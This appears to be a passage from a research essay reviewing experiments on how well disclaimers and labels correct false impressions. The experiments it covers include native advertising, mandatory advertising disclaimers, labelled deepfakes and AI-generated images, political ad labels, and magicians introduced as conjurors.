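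This evidence shows that the claim misleads people, but it doesn't show how much the disclaimer corrects the false belief. Smokers may have picked up the belief from friends, or from the word "natural" on food. Many may never have read the disclaimer, and the belief might have spread further without it. In *Interest in "organic," "natural," and "additive-free" cigarettes after hearing about toxic chemicals*, Baig, Byron and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,101 American smokers by telephone and randomly varied how they described the cigarettes. This is a good way to study the appeal of the words, but not the effect of a disclaimer that qualifies them.

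The mistake can do serious harm. Taha describes survey evidence on "light" cigarettes, which smokers also wrongly believed were safer. Smokers who had switched to them to protect their health were markedly less likely to quit later.

### Advertisements that look like articles

Native advertising is paid content that a publisher formats like its own articles. It attracts readers because it resembles journalism, and often only a label distinguishes the two.

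Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, tested such labels on a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most of them read a 515-word article about mobile banking, sponsored by Bank of America, on a page of the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or the website Vox. The label's wording and appearance varied between participants. A smaller group saw the same text as an ordinary news story with a display advertisement in the middle. Afterwards, participants said whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where.

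Only 9% of the people who read the labelled article recognised that the article itself was an advertisement. The share depended on the label.

| Feature of the label | Version | Share who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| | "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| | "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Visibility | Small, pale grey text | 5.5% |
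| | Larger text on a red background | 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent | 6.6% |
| | Present | 10.5% |

The differences for wording and visibility were statistically significant, and the one for the logo was borderline. Younger and better-educated readers were more likely to recognise the advertisement. The 9% may be slightly too low because, as Amazeen and Wojdynski concede, some people may have known the bank paid for the article but thought the question was about banner advertisements.

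Wojdynski had found much the same in earlier work with Evans. In their first study, 17 of the 242 readers (7%) identified the paid article as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers, reports that readers were seven times more likely to identify an article as advertising if it was labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it was labelled "brand voice" or "presented by".

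Their second study tracked readers' eye movements, so it could separate seeing the label from understanding it. Brandknew's *Consumers Can't Tell Native Ads From Editorial Content* reports that 90% of readers saw the label when it was in the middle of the page, 60% when it was at the bottom and 40% when it was at the top, but only 18.3% of all readers identified the article as a paid message. If the three groups were about equal in size, about 63% of readers saw the label, and fewer than a third of those understood what it meant. Moving the label to the middle of the page would help more readers see it, but most of those who didn't recognize the article as paid had already seen the label.

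In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognised the sponsored article as advertising rated its publisher's credibility lower, at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46 among readers who took the article for journalism. On a scale from 0 to 100, they also felt colder towards advertising in general (34 against 46) and warmer towards journalism (60 against 51). Amazeen and Wojdynski suggest that people who can spot imitation journalism may value real journalism more.

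That explanation is weak. Amazeen and Wojdynski could randomly assign the labels but not recognition. The recognisers numbered fewer than 70 and were younger and better educated than the rest, so they may have liked journalism more to begin with. The same weakness affects the lower ratings for publishers, although other studies have found the same drop. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust*, Amazeen and Muddiman found that attitudes towards publishers and their perceived credibility fell for both established newspapers and online outlets, with a larger fall for the online outlets.

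The two also raised recognition of native advertising by giving readers a generic warning beforehand, telling them only that such articles exist. This result suggests that readers miss native advertising partly because they don't know what to look for, and a label can't easily teach them that while they are reading.

Amazeen and Wojdynski also cite earlier studies in which readers who recognised native advertising were less inclined to share it or do what it recommended. If that holds up, labels on native advertising fail mainly because people miss or misunderstand them, whereas readers of financial warnings understood them and still didn't adjust. A more explicit label should therefore help readers of native advertising more than readers of company forecasts.

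### Retouched photographs

Labels on retouched photographs of models are meant to stop viewers from comparing themselves with bodies that don't exist. *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* (2014) describes proposals for such labels in France, Australia and the United Kingdom. A 2012 Israeli law made the labels compulsory and also banned the use of models with a body mass index below 18.5.

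*Altered Images* (2016), an article on beauty ideals, discusses why the labels work less well than hoped. People seem to go on treating retouched bodies as ideals even after learning that the pictures aren't real. Selimbegovic and Chatard suggest that a label makes viewers look harder at the picture, so they think more about what it means, are reminded that being beautiful means looking like that, and remember it better. Tiggemann and others gave a similar account of another experiment. If they are right, a label can lead viewers to compare themselves more with the person pictured, which it is meant to prevent.

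A simpler difficulty is that correcting a viewer's belief about a model doesn't change the viewer's ideal. A reader who learns that a bank paid for an article has a reason to trust it less, but a viewer who learns that software narrowed a model's waist may still want to look like that. Retouched photographs resemble case C in that people respond to something they know is unreal, but many of these viewers would be glad to stop responding.

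*Altered Images* warns that experiments can capture only part of the influence of such pictures, which builds up over years and depends on the surrounding culture. So the labels' failure in one session doesn't show what decades of labels would do. A labeling law might also lead advertisers to retouch less, to avoid having to admit it, and an experiment on viewers can't detect that.

### Green and Armstrong's review

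Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising*, reviewed 18 experimental studies and found no evidence that consumers benefit from compulsory disclaimers. They concluded that the disclaimers increased confusion in all 18 studies and were useless or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

Some of the 18 studies directly concern products that sell because they resemble other products. In one, Jacoby and Raskopf showed football jerseys to 1,471 randomly chosen Americans in their homes. Some jerseys bore the words "Not authorized or sponsored by the N.F.L." (the American professional football league). The words made no meaningful difference to whether people were confused, how good they thought the jerseys were or which ones they preferred.

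In another set of experiments, Mason, Scammon and Fang tested the statement that appears on American dietary supplements saying the Food and Drug Administration hasn't evaluated the maker's claims. The statement did not change how 78 supplement users saw a fictional energy product. In a second experiment with 199 people, it improved the product's image among those who already took supplements.

Other studies in the review have little to do with disclaimers as defined here. In one, a sign reading "No diving" beside shallow water made teenage boys more likely to dive. In another, people ate up to 50% more sweets when the label said "low fat". The diving sign doesn't deny anything the pool's appearance suggests, and "low fat" is a selling point. Green and Armstrong also describe only what people did, so it is hard to see how either result counts as confusion.

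Even in Green and Armstrong's account, several results suggest that disclaimers can help. A court had ordered a drug company to state that it had no connection with a German firm of a similar name. When Jacoby and Szybillo tested the statement on 600 doctors and pharmacists, it reduced wrong answers modestly, from 58% to 46%. Oddly, an announcement that the two companies were connected led fewer people to believe it than the denial did.

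In a test by Sah and others, patients who learned of a doctor's conflict of interest trusted the doctor less and were less inclined to accept the treatment, which was arguably the purpose of the disclosure. But the patients also worried that refusing would look like an accusation. As evidence that sellers' own warnings are useful, Green and Armstrong also cite an analysis by Cox and others of 15 studies of safety warnings. The warnings raised compliance by an average of 15.7%, though in a third of the comparisons they had no effect or made matters worse.

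Some of the samples are tiny. In a study of a herbal remedy for prostate trouble, six of the 15 men who read a disclaimer (40%) would have made a poor choice, compared with two of the nine who didn't (22%).

Green and Armstrong also ran their own experiment, for a court case about dentists in Florida. The state required dentists who advertised credentials from the American Academy of Implant Dentistry to add that neither the state's dental board nor the American Dental Association recognised the academy as a specialty accrediting body. The researchers commissioned interviews with 317 people in shopping malls, without telling the interviewers who was paying for the study or why. Each person compared an advertisement for a dentist with the academy's credentials to one for a dentist without them, and said which dentist they would recommend to a friend.

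Without the disclaimer, 13% of participants recommended the dentist who had no credentials, compared with 21% with it. Green and Armstrong describe this as 1.6 times as many bad decisions, but the groups had only 112 and 100 members. If the disclaimer had no effect, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance in about one experiment in seven. Also, the people who gave the credentials less weight did not necessarily all make a mistake, because the disclaimer gave them a true reason to do so.

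They also report that 48% of those who read the disclaimer agreed that the academy was "not a bona fide credentialing organization", against 36% of the others. This is better evidence of harm, since the academy does train and test dentists. But the disclaimer said that official bodies did not recognise the academy as a "bona fide specialty accrediting organization". That was bad drafting, so the result is weak evidence against disclaimers in general. A friendlier version that Green and Armstrong wrote reduced the share recommending the other dentist to 15%.

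They say openly that the US Constitution gives businesses as well as citizens an unconditional right to free speech. They would allow a compulsory disclaimer only after experiments had proved a lasting net benefit without serious harm to any buyer or seller, and they expect that such a test would end compulsory disclaimers. This view doesn't make their results wrong, and they sent their summaries to the original researchers for correction.

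The selection of studies is a bigger problem. Green and Armstrong searched databases, but found the most by contacting legal scholars and leading researchers and by checking the references of key studies. Their references omit *Worthless Warnings* and the studies by Hastak and Mazis, all of which tested advertisements with and without disclaimers. Those studies would have supported the complaint against the SEC's wording and "results not typical". They would also have supplied two examples of disclaimers that did much of what they were meant to do, the blunter fund warning and the stated average weight loss.

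The review still supports a narrower claim, that officials often require disclaimers without testing them and that many of those disclaimers do nothing. That is a good reason to test the wording first, but it doesn't show that no wording would work.

### Stating the fact and hedging about it

In the experiments on funds, diets and native advertising, disclaimers worked better when they stated the relevant fact outright. "Strong past performance is often a matter of chance" beat "does not guarantee", and "paid advertisement" beat "partner content". But bluntness can't be the whole explanation, because "You are not likely to have similar results" and "Not authorized or sponsored by the N.F.L." are also blunt, and neither worked well.

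Those two sentences only deny something. The wordings that did better also gave readers something to believe instead: a typical weight loss, a reason why the fund had done well, or the name of whoever paid for the article. This fits Kuhn and colleagues' point about corrections that offer no replacement. "Results not typical" rejects the testimonial's number without supplying another, so readers go back to the testimonial's number.

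The experiments don't prove this explanation. Unlike the SEC's warning, Mercer and colleagues' blunter one told readers what not to expect, cited research and gave a cause, and any of these differences might explain the result. Amazeen and Wojdynski came closer to isolating the effect of wording, because they varied it separately from the label's size and colour. But their most explicit label also named the bank, and 88% of its readers still didn't recognise the advertisement as one.

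Advertisers also have reasons to prefer the weaker phrase. Amazeen and Wojdynski cite evidence gathered by Einstein, a critic of native advertising, that publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained that readers recognised the content too easily. The SEC accepts any wording of its sentence about past performance that clearly communicates the same information. Since the information is only that high returns aren't guaranteed, a fund company can comply with a sentence that has no effect on investors.

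## Experiments on labelled deepfakes and other AI-generated media

Deepfakes are a good test of the last of the four steps from a label to a judgement, because a viewer who learns that a confession is a deepfake should ignore it. The right response to a dieter's story is less clear, since a reader who learns that the weight loss was unusual can still learn something from it and has to guess how far to lower their expectations. If people accept that a video is fake but still judge the man in it guilty because of what he says, they have believed the label and failed to apply it.

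### Two fake confessions

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, two of them with the clip of the bribed official. They filmed an actor as the official, whom they named John Carter, and made the deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. They also made a control version of the real recording, in which the noise of a slot machine drowns out the incriminating words. This version measured what viewers thought of Carter without the confession. Earlier experiments on deepfake warnings lacked such a baseline, and most used a satirical deepfake that was already in circulation.

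In the first experiment, 75 Americans watched the deepfake after reading a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and a short explanation of deepfakes. Another 100 watched the control version without a warning. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), and explained their answers. The warned viewers gave him an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also thought him less suitable for public office.

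Clark and Lewandowsky used participants' explanations to count those who judged Carter guilty because of what the video contained. They found 40 among the 75 warned viewers (53%) and 12 among the 100 people in the control group. Fifty-two of the warned viewers (69%) said that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 (54%) still relied on it. The other 46% disregarded the confession. Multiplying 69% by 46% gives about 0.32 for s, the share of warned viewers who both believed the label and disregarded the confession.

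Even the 69% figure may overstate the label's effect. Only 22 of the 52 gave the warning as a reason for thinking the video was fake, while 32 mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. As deepfakes improve, viewers will have fewer such clues and must rely more on the label.

The second experiment divided 275 Americans into seven groups. Six groups watched either the deepfake or the real recording, with no warning, the specific warning, or a generic warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The seventh watched the control version. In the third experiment, 223 people in the UK watched Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confess to her followers that she had eaten meat. The table gives the share of each group who believed the confession because of the video.

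| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

In the control group for the official, the figure was 10.4%. The deepfake raised reliance on the video by 76.1 percentage points without a warning and by 36.7 with a specific warning, so the warning removed about 52% of the effect. Average guilt ratings were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect on guilt ratings. These estimates are rough because only 34 people saw the deepfake with a specific warning. Allowing for chance in that group alone, the 52% could be anywhere from about 30% to 74%. The third experiment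 had no control group, so the same proportion can't be calculated for the influencer.

The generic warning did not change people's belief about whether Carter's video was a deepfake, but it lowered his guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as much as the specific warning did. Belief about the video's origin also seems to have mattered little within the warned groups. In the first and third experiments together, 43 of the 82 warned viewers who thought the video was fake relied on it (52%), compared with 25 of the 43 who did not think so (58%). Viewers were not randomly assigned to these beliefs, and the groups are small. But the two results together suggest that the warnings worked more by making people slower to call anyone guilty than by convincing them that this particular video was fake.

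Warnings can also make people doubt genuine video. The generic warning lowered the guilt rating for the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may make people cynical about video in general. Falsely labelling the real recording as a deepfake cut reliance on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A guilty politician could exploit this by calling a genuine recording fake, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend".

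### Whether viewers were judging a story

Clark and Lewandowsky call their experiments "nested fiction" because a fictional man appears in a fictional deepfake. They can't rule out that some participants judged him within the story, as they would a character in a detective film, where a confession on screen usually means that he did it. Those participants' answers would reveal little about how people treat evidence.

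They reply that participants' written explanations dealt directly with the evidence and its credibility, and that none suggested confusion about what was fictional. This is a good answer to the worry that participants were confused, but a weaker one to the worry that they were playing along, because someone playing along would write "He admitted that he took the money", and so would someone swayed by the deepfake.

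Spearing and colleagues reduced the problem but did not remove it. Their politician, Christian Whittaker, is also fictional, but he does not appear in the deepfake. Participants first read a 399-word account of the hit-and-run accident, including a statement in which Whittaker complains about the dangerous road, and then watched the deepfake, in which a woman accuses him. People who read only the account still had a full story to judge.

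Warned viewers still thought Whittaker guiltier than did readers who had no reason to suspect him, but some of that difference may reflect reasonable doubt about the warning. It described the content as "likely to be false", so a careful viewer could still see some chance that he did it. Also, nobody suggested another driver as the culprit. Spearing and colleagues think this is why people kept using the accusation, and suggest testing warnings that explain why someone made the deepfake.

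Spearing and colleagues had hoped to strengthen the warning by making the witness less credible. In their first experiment she spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. But the British participants believed the Indian-accented version more. The researchers suspect that people notice the flaws of an artificial voice more easily in an accent they know well.

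In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the fictitious witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Her credentials had no effect on whether people thought the video was fake, but they accounted for about 10% of the variance in judgements of Whittaker's guilt, compared with 6% for the warning that the video was a deepfake. The warning helped less when the voiceover had already discredited her, and together they removed only about half of the effect the video had with a credible witness and no warning. Spearing and colleagues don't recommend discrediting people in deepfakes, since a real person in that position would be a victim.

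An experiment using deepfakes of real politicians avoids the fiction problem. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, whose work Petrova describes, recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an extreme speech against immigrants. Other participants watched genuine speeches.

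Viewers in both countries found the fake clips far less believable than the genuine ones, yet they thought worse of the politicians afterwards. A fact-check shown straight after the clip made people even less likely to believe it, but did not repair the politician's reputation. The clips did not persuade viewers of the opinions voiced in them, so Americans did not come to view the riot more favourably. The damage was greatest among each politician's own supporters, partly because opponents already had little respect for the politician.

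This is the best evidence that a fake can do harm without fooling people, although it also suggests that the harm is limited. Participants answered questions three times within a week, and most of the damage had faded by the end. A real campaign could show such a clip repeatedly, and a second viewing deepened the damage among the Americans. The clips also had small visual glitches and showed politicians saying things wildly out of character, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle fakes.

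None of these experiments shows that video is especially hard to disregard. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found the evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive inconclusive, largely because many experimenters had not compared them with anything else, such as the same falsehood in writing. Neither Clark and Lewandowsky nor Spearing and colleagues made that comparison. A labelled transcript of Carter's confession might have had the same lingering effect. If so, a rule that singles out deepfakes would address only part of the problem.

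### Remembering which clips were fake

Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) report a much more encouraging result in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*. They showed 204 people, mostly young adults, 51 short clips of then US president Joe Biden. Some clips were real and others were deepfakes made by the researchers, and each had a caption identifying which it was. Afterwards, participants read a list of the statements from the clips and tried to recall how each clip had been labelled. They correctly recalled the labels for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips.

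This does not contradict Clark and Lewandowsky, because it concerns a different outcome. Tenhundfeld and colleagues measured whether participants believed a statement came from a clip labelled "Deepfake". Most of Clark and Lewandowsky's warned viewers also knew that their video was fake, but half of them still relied on it. Tenhundfeld's participants liked Biden no more or less after the clips, which is mildly reassuring, but each had watched real and fake statements on many subjects, so this average could not reveal the effect of any one fake.

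The 93.8% is also hard to attribute to the labels, because every participant saw labels on every clip. Many of the fake statements were outlandish, such as Biden saying you sometimes have to lie through your teeth to get elected, so somebody who had forgotten the label could often guess the right answer. Participants who found the fake statements more believable did worse. Participants also tended to call clips fake when unsure, which raises the score for deepfakes and lowers it for real clips. They misremembered about one in six real statements as deepfakes.

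### Labels on social media posts

Clark and Lewandowsky's warnings filled the screen before the video began. Platforms mostly put a few words next to a post, and these labels have smaller effects. Wittenberg and colleagues tested them in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI-made picture, did an unrelated task and then said how much they believed the post's claim.

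In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post by 0.14 standard deviations, which put the average person who saw that label at about the 44th percentile of belief among people who saw the post without a label. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, to about the 39th percentile, and "False" had nearly as large an effect (0.23).

The second experiment combined process labels and harm labels. Together, "generated using artificial intelligence" and "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect of any label in the two experiments. Neither part strengthened the other, and there were signs that their effects partly overlapped. A platform that wants to reduce false beliefs therefore has a good reason to add the harm wording, but it must first identify which pictures mislead, which is much harder than identifying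 which ones AI made.

The "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" had reduced stated sharing and liking in the first. A label that mentions only AI can therefore make people somewhat more doubtful about a fabricated disaster photograph without reducing their stated willingness to share it.

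*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch experiment that at first seems to contradict these results. A representative sample of 1,018 people from the Dutch population saw a post with an AI-made picture and a false claim about climate change or immigration. One picture showed the Frisian Islands under water. Depending on the group, the post carried no label, a notice headed "Made with AI", a notice from fact-checkers, or a community note (a correction written by other users). All three notices said that AI had made the picture and that the claim was misleading.

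Weikmann and colleagues concluded that the labels were ineffective overall. On a seven-point scale, average belief in the claim was 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with the AI notice, 2.76 with the fact-check and 2.69 with the community note. If the labels had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance in about one experiment in seven.

The conclusion is too strong. The AI notice lowered belief by about 0.12 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 that Wittenberg and colleagues found for their AI label. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes about 1,000 people in each group, but Weikmann and colleagues had about 250. Belief was also low to begin with, so the labels had little room to lower it. The Dutch result is better read as another sign that labels on posts have a small effect than as evidence that they have none.

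Community notes on immigration did lower belief, from 3.31 to 2.56. They reduced the picture's credibility most among people who were hostile to immigration or distrusted fact-checkers, perhaps because people who dismiss official corrections listen to other users. But this was one positive result among many tests, and the notes did not work on the climate pictures, so the result needs repeating before a platform relies on it.

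### Labelled arguments

AI labels have also had little effect on how persuasive written messages are. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had OpenAI's GPT-4o write messages in favour of four little-known policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and corrected any factual errors by hand. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading one of the messages. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author.

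The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who received a label, 92% believed it, but the label did not significantly affect how much their opinions changed. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points. Given the margin of error, it could have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total. Labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Only older people seemed to be less persuaded by a message with the AI label than by one with the human label.

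This is strong evidence about labelled arguments but weak evidence about disclaimers. An argument for paying student athletes doesn't work by resembling something it is not, while a fabricated photograph depends much more on its apparent origin. The argument's facts are just as true if a machine assembled them, so a reader who believes the label has no particular reason to resist. The label may even have made the message more persuasive, because it described the model as an expert trained in US policy.

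Other researchers have found that AI labels do weaken messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than the same arguments under a human name. In another, people rated the labelled source as less competent, but were just as willing to use and share its advice. One likely reason for the disagreement is that people can be persuaded by an argument they rate as unpersuasive. The Stanford team measured changes in opinion, and cites earlier work in which people's ratings of political messages did not reliably predict the messages' effects. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review for clinicians, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made health corrections less persuasive, but that strong arguments partly offset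 this.

### Effects on everything else in the feed

Almost all the experiments so far tested labels on fakes. Platforms that label AI-made content also label true and harmless items, and they leave many other items unlabelled. Both may change what people believe. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label made people doubt headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Readers assumed that AI had produced the whole story.

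*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment described earlier, in which labels on AI-made pictures made people more willing to believe false claims beside human-made ones. The researchers began with five discussion groups of Europeans and Americans, who were wary of how platforms would apply labels but expected them to help people avoid deception. They then asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-made or human-made pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues had used only misleading AI-made pictures, so a participant who distrusted every labelled post would have been right every time. In this experiment the same habit led to mistakes, because some AI-made pictures accompanied true claims.

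Höltervennhoff and colleagues call this overreliance, since people used the label as a test of truth. A real photograph with a false caption, an old form of misinformation, carries no AI label and so seems more credible when other posts are labelled.

Labelling some items may also make unlabelled ones seem more genuine, which is known as the implied authenticity effect. Wittenberg and colleagues had raised this possibility, and Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested it on 877 German Instagram users. Each user looked at 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and said whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI pictures were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

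Labelling a picture reduced belief in the event it showed by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels also raised belief in the events shown in unlabelled pictures by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The label's wording made no difference, unlike in Wittenberg's experiments, probably because the text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the picture.

The side effect exists, but in this experiment it was much smaller than the benefit, and part of it was desirable. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, which is a gain in accuracy, while belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, too little to distinguish from zero.

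The balance depends on how many fakes the platform catches. Suppose that it labels a share p of them, that each labelled fake loses 0.091 in belief and that each unlabelled fake gains 0.019. The average change in belief in fakes is then

−0.091p + 0.019(1 − p)

which is zero when p is about 0.17. A platform that labelled fewer than one fake in six would, on these figures, leave people believing fakes slightly more than if it labelled none. With the smaller gain of 0.011 the threshold is about one in nine. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platforms labelling 61% of their test uploads, well above either figure. The calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. But it treats all fakes alike, and the few that slip through may be the ones that someone designed to do harm.

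These results run in the opposite direction to Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning, which made people doubt a real confession. This may be because viewers who are told only that fakes exist can't tell which videos to doubt, so they doubt them all a little, while viewers who see labels on certain pictures may infer that the platform has checked the rest.

### Labels on advertisements

MediaScience, a research company, showed 900 Americans video advertisements with one of four AI labels or none. According to TV Technology's *Study*, a text label during the first three seconds raised viewers' awareness that AI had made the advertisement by 28%, and one that stayed on screen throughout raised it by 36%. The labels made no significant difference to which brand people chose, how much they liked the advertisement or how well made they thought it was. An icon was the most popular design, preferred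 by 42%, but it informed people the least.

MediaScience did the work with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that MediaScience itself developed. A company that sells AI-made video benefits from the finding that labels don't hurt sales, and its chief executive summed up the results by telling advertisers not to be afraid of the label. The finding is still plausible, since most people's desire for an advertised snack doesn't depend on believing that a camera crew filmed the advertisement. In the model of what a label costs the seller, B, the part of the appeal that needs a false belief, is close to zero, so even a label that everyone understands takes almost nothing away. An AI-made picture that showed the snack as better than it is would be a different case, which MediaScience's results don't cover.

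Labels seem to hurt political advertisements more. The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation tested two versions of a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate. Both had the same script, but one used no AI and the other had an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some people saw each version with the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and recorded their reactions moment by moment. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that approval fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, even when the advertisement contained no AI content. Viewers then paid closer attention and became more sceptical.

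Since the AI-free version suffered too, people were evidently reacting to the disclaimer and not to anything artificial in the video. The wording may have made this worse, because "manipulated" is one of the words that people associate most strongly with misleading content, and the disclaimer doesn't say whether AI invented a speech or only cleaned up the sound. According to the AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood*, the professionals who create and test political messages designed the research. Disclosure laws burden these professionals, so they have a reason to emphasise the penalty, but other researchers have also found one.

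Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University made advertisements for fictional candidates and tested the AI labels that two states require on political advertisements. Florida's label says that the video was created wholly or partly with generative AI. Michigan's says that it has been "manipulated by technical means" and shows "speech or conduct that did not occur". Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that the labels either worsened viewers' opinions of the candidate or left them unchanged, whatever the candidate's party. In attack advertisements, viewers tended to think worse of the candidate who had paid for the attack than of its target.

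That is nearly the reverse of what happened to Pelosi and Buma. One explanation is that a political advertisement names its sponsor, so viewers who learn that the video is artificial have someone to blame, whereas an anonymous deepfake leaves them no one to blame but the person it shows. If that is right, a label should protect the target better when it also identifies who made the fake. None of these experiments tested this directly.

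Brennen told Marketplace, in *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), that the label's wording clearly mattered. The size of the type mattered too. In the political consultants' experiment, trust fell when the label was large, but many viewers did not notice it when it was small. A campaign that must carry the label therefore has an incentive to print it as small as the law allows.

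## Experiments on parody, fiction and magic shows labelled as such

Conjurors, novelists and parodists usually admit that what they present isn't real, and people enjoy it without needing to be fooled. Experiments on their work are therefore the closest tests of case C, in which the audience knows the truth and responds all the same. But in most of these experiments, some of the audience came away with a false belief that the label should have ruled out, so case A applies to them.

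### Conjurors introduced as conjurors

In 1980 the psychologists Victor Benassi and Barry Singer, of California State University, published experiments in which a student named Craig Reynolds performed for university classes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cherished beliefs* describes the act. Reynolds, bearded and wearing a choir robe, read written messages while blindfolded and made a metal bar bend by stroking it. Before he came in, the regular teacher hinted to some classes, strongly or weakly, that he had psychic powers, and told others that he would only perform tricks that imitate such powers. Reynolds made no open claim either way.

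In each class, between 58% and 77% of the students decided that the performer was psychic. Students whose teacher had introduced him as a psychic were more likely to think so, but more than half still did when the teacher had called him a conjuror. If the introduction accounts for the whole range, introducing him honestly reduced the share who thought he was psychic by about 19 percentage points. Singer and Benassi concluded that people go on believing in someone's psychic powers "when they know better".

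That conclusion may be too strong. Benassi and Singer sorted students' written comments and reactions by whether the writer seemed to see Reynolds as a psychic, a magician or something religious or demonic. A student who wrote that Reynolds had read people's minds may have been describing the act rather than explaining it. The researchers also didn't measure beliefs beforehand, so they couldn't tell how many students the act had converted.

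Later researchers collected ratings instead of comments. Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn (2015), in *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation*, had a magician perform for 91 psychology students in London. A volunteer wrote down the names of five living people and one dead person, and the magician stood a lit candle on each name. The volunteer blew the candles out, and about 20 seconds later the one on the dead person's name relit itself. Half the students had read that the performer was a professional magician, and the other half that he was a psychic.

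On average, the magician group rated psychic powers 2.11 out of 7 as an explanation, compared with 2.82 in the psychic group. They also agreed more strongly that what they saw was ordinary trickery, at 5.89 against 5.02. So the label worked to some extent, although few people in either group took the candle for a message from the dead.

In *Magic Performances*, Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) then ran three similar experiments with 261 students in all. In the first, a magician did tricks with cards and locks. In the other two, a different magician acted as a medium and gave an accomplice in the audience accurate details about a dead relative. Whether students had read that the performer was a magician or a psychic made no difference in any of the three experiments, even though those in the second and third had to summarise what they had read and write down the performer's profession.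 The choice of act mattered more, as students rated psychic powers as an explanation about 1.1 points higher for the medium than for the card and lock tricks.

Of the 261 students, 96 (37%) agreed both that the performer had used trickery and that he had psychic powers. Lesaffre and colleagues suspect that their own wording contributed to this. To make the two texts comparable, they had kept them nearly identical, with the performer impressing university researchers with either his "conjuring" or his "psychic" skills. A student who read either text quickly would mainly have learned that he was good at what he did.

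The medium's act was strong. When Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, in *Talking to the dead in the classroom*, staged a version of it for 419 Swiss students without any warning, 65% reported having seen a genuine paranormal event. But these experiments don't establish that a label works for a weak performance and fails for a strong one. The label failed for the card tricks too, and the experiments differed in their performers and wording as well as their tricks. All of them also began with a spoken introduction that contradicted the label, which matters a good deal for the best-known experiment of this kind.

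### Mind reading that sounds like science

A mentalist is a magician who appears to read or control minds. *Explaining apparently impossible phenomena* (Gronchi, Perini and colleagues, 2024) reports that mentalists presented themselves as psychics until about the 1980s, when audiences stopped finding this convincing. Most now claim to be experts in body language or influence. The British magician Derren Brown openly mixes trickery with psychology, and an audience can't easily tell which of his explanations are part of the act.

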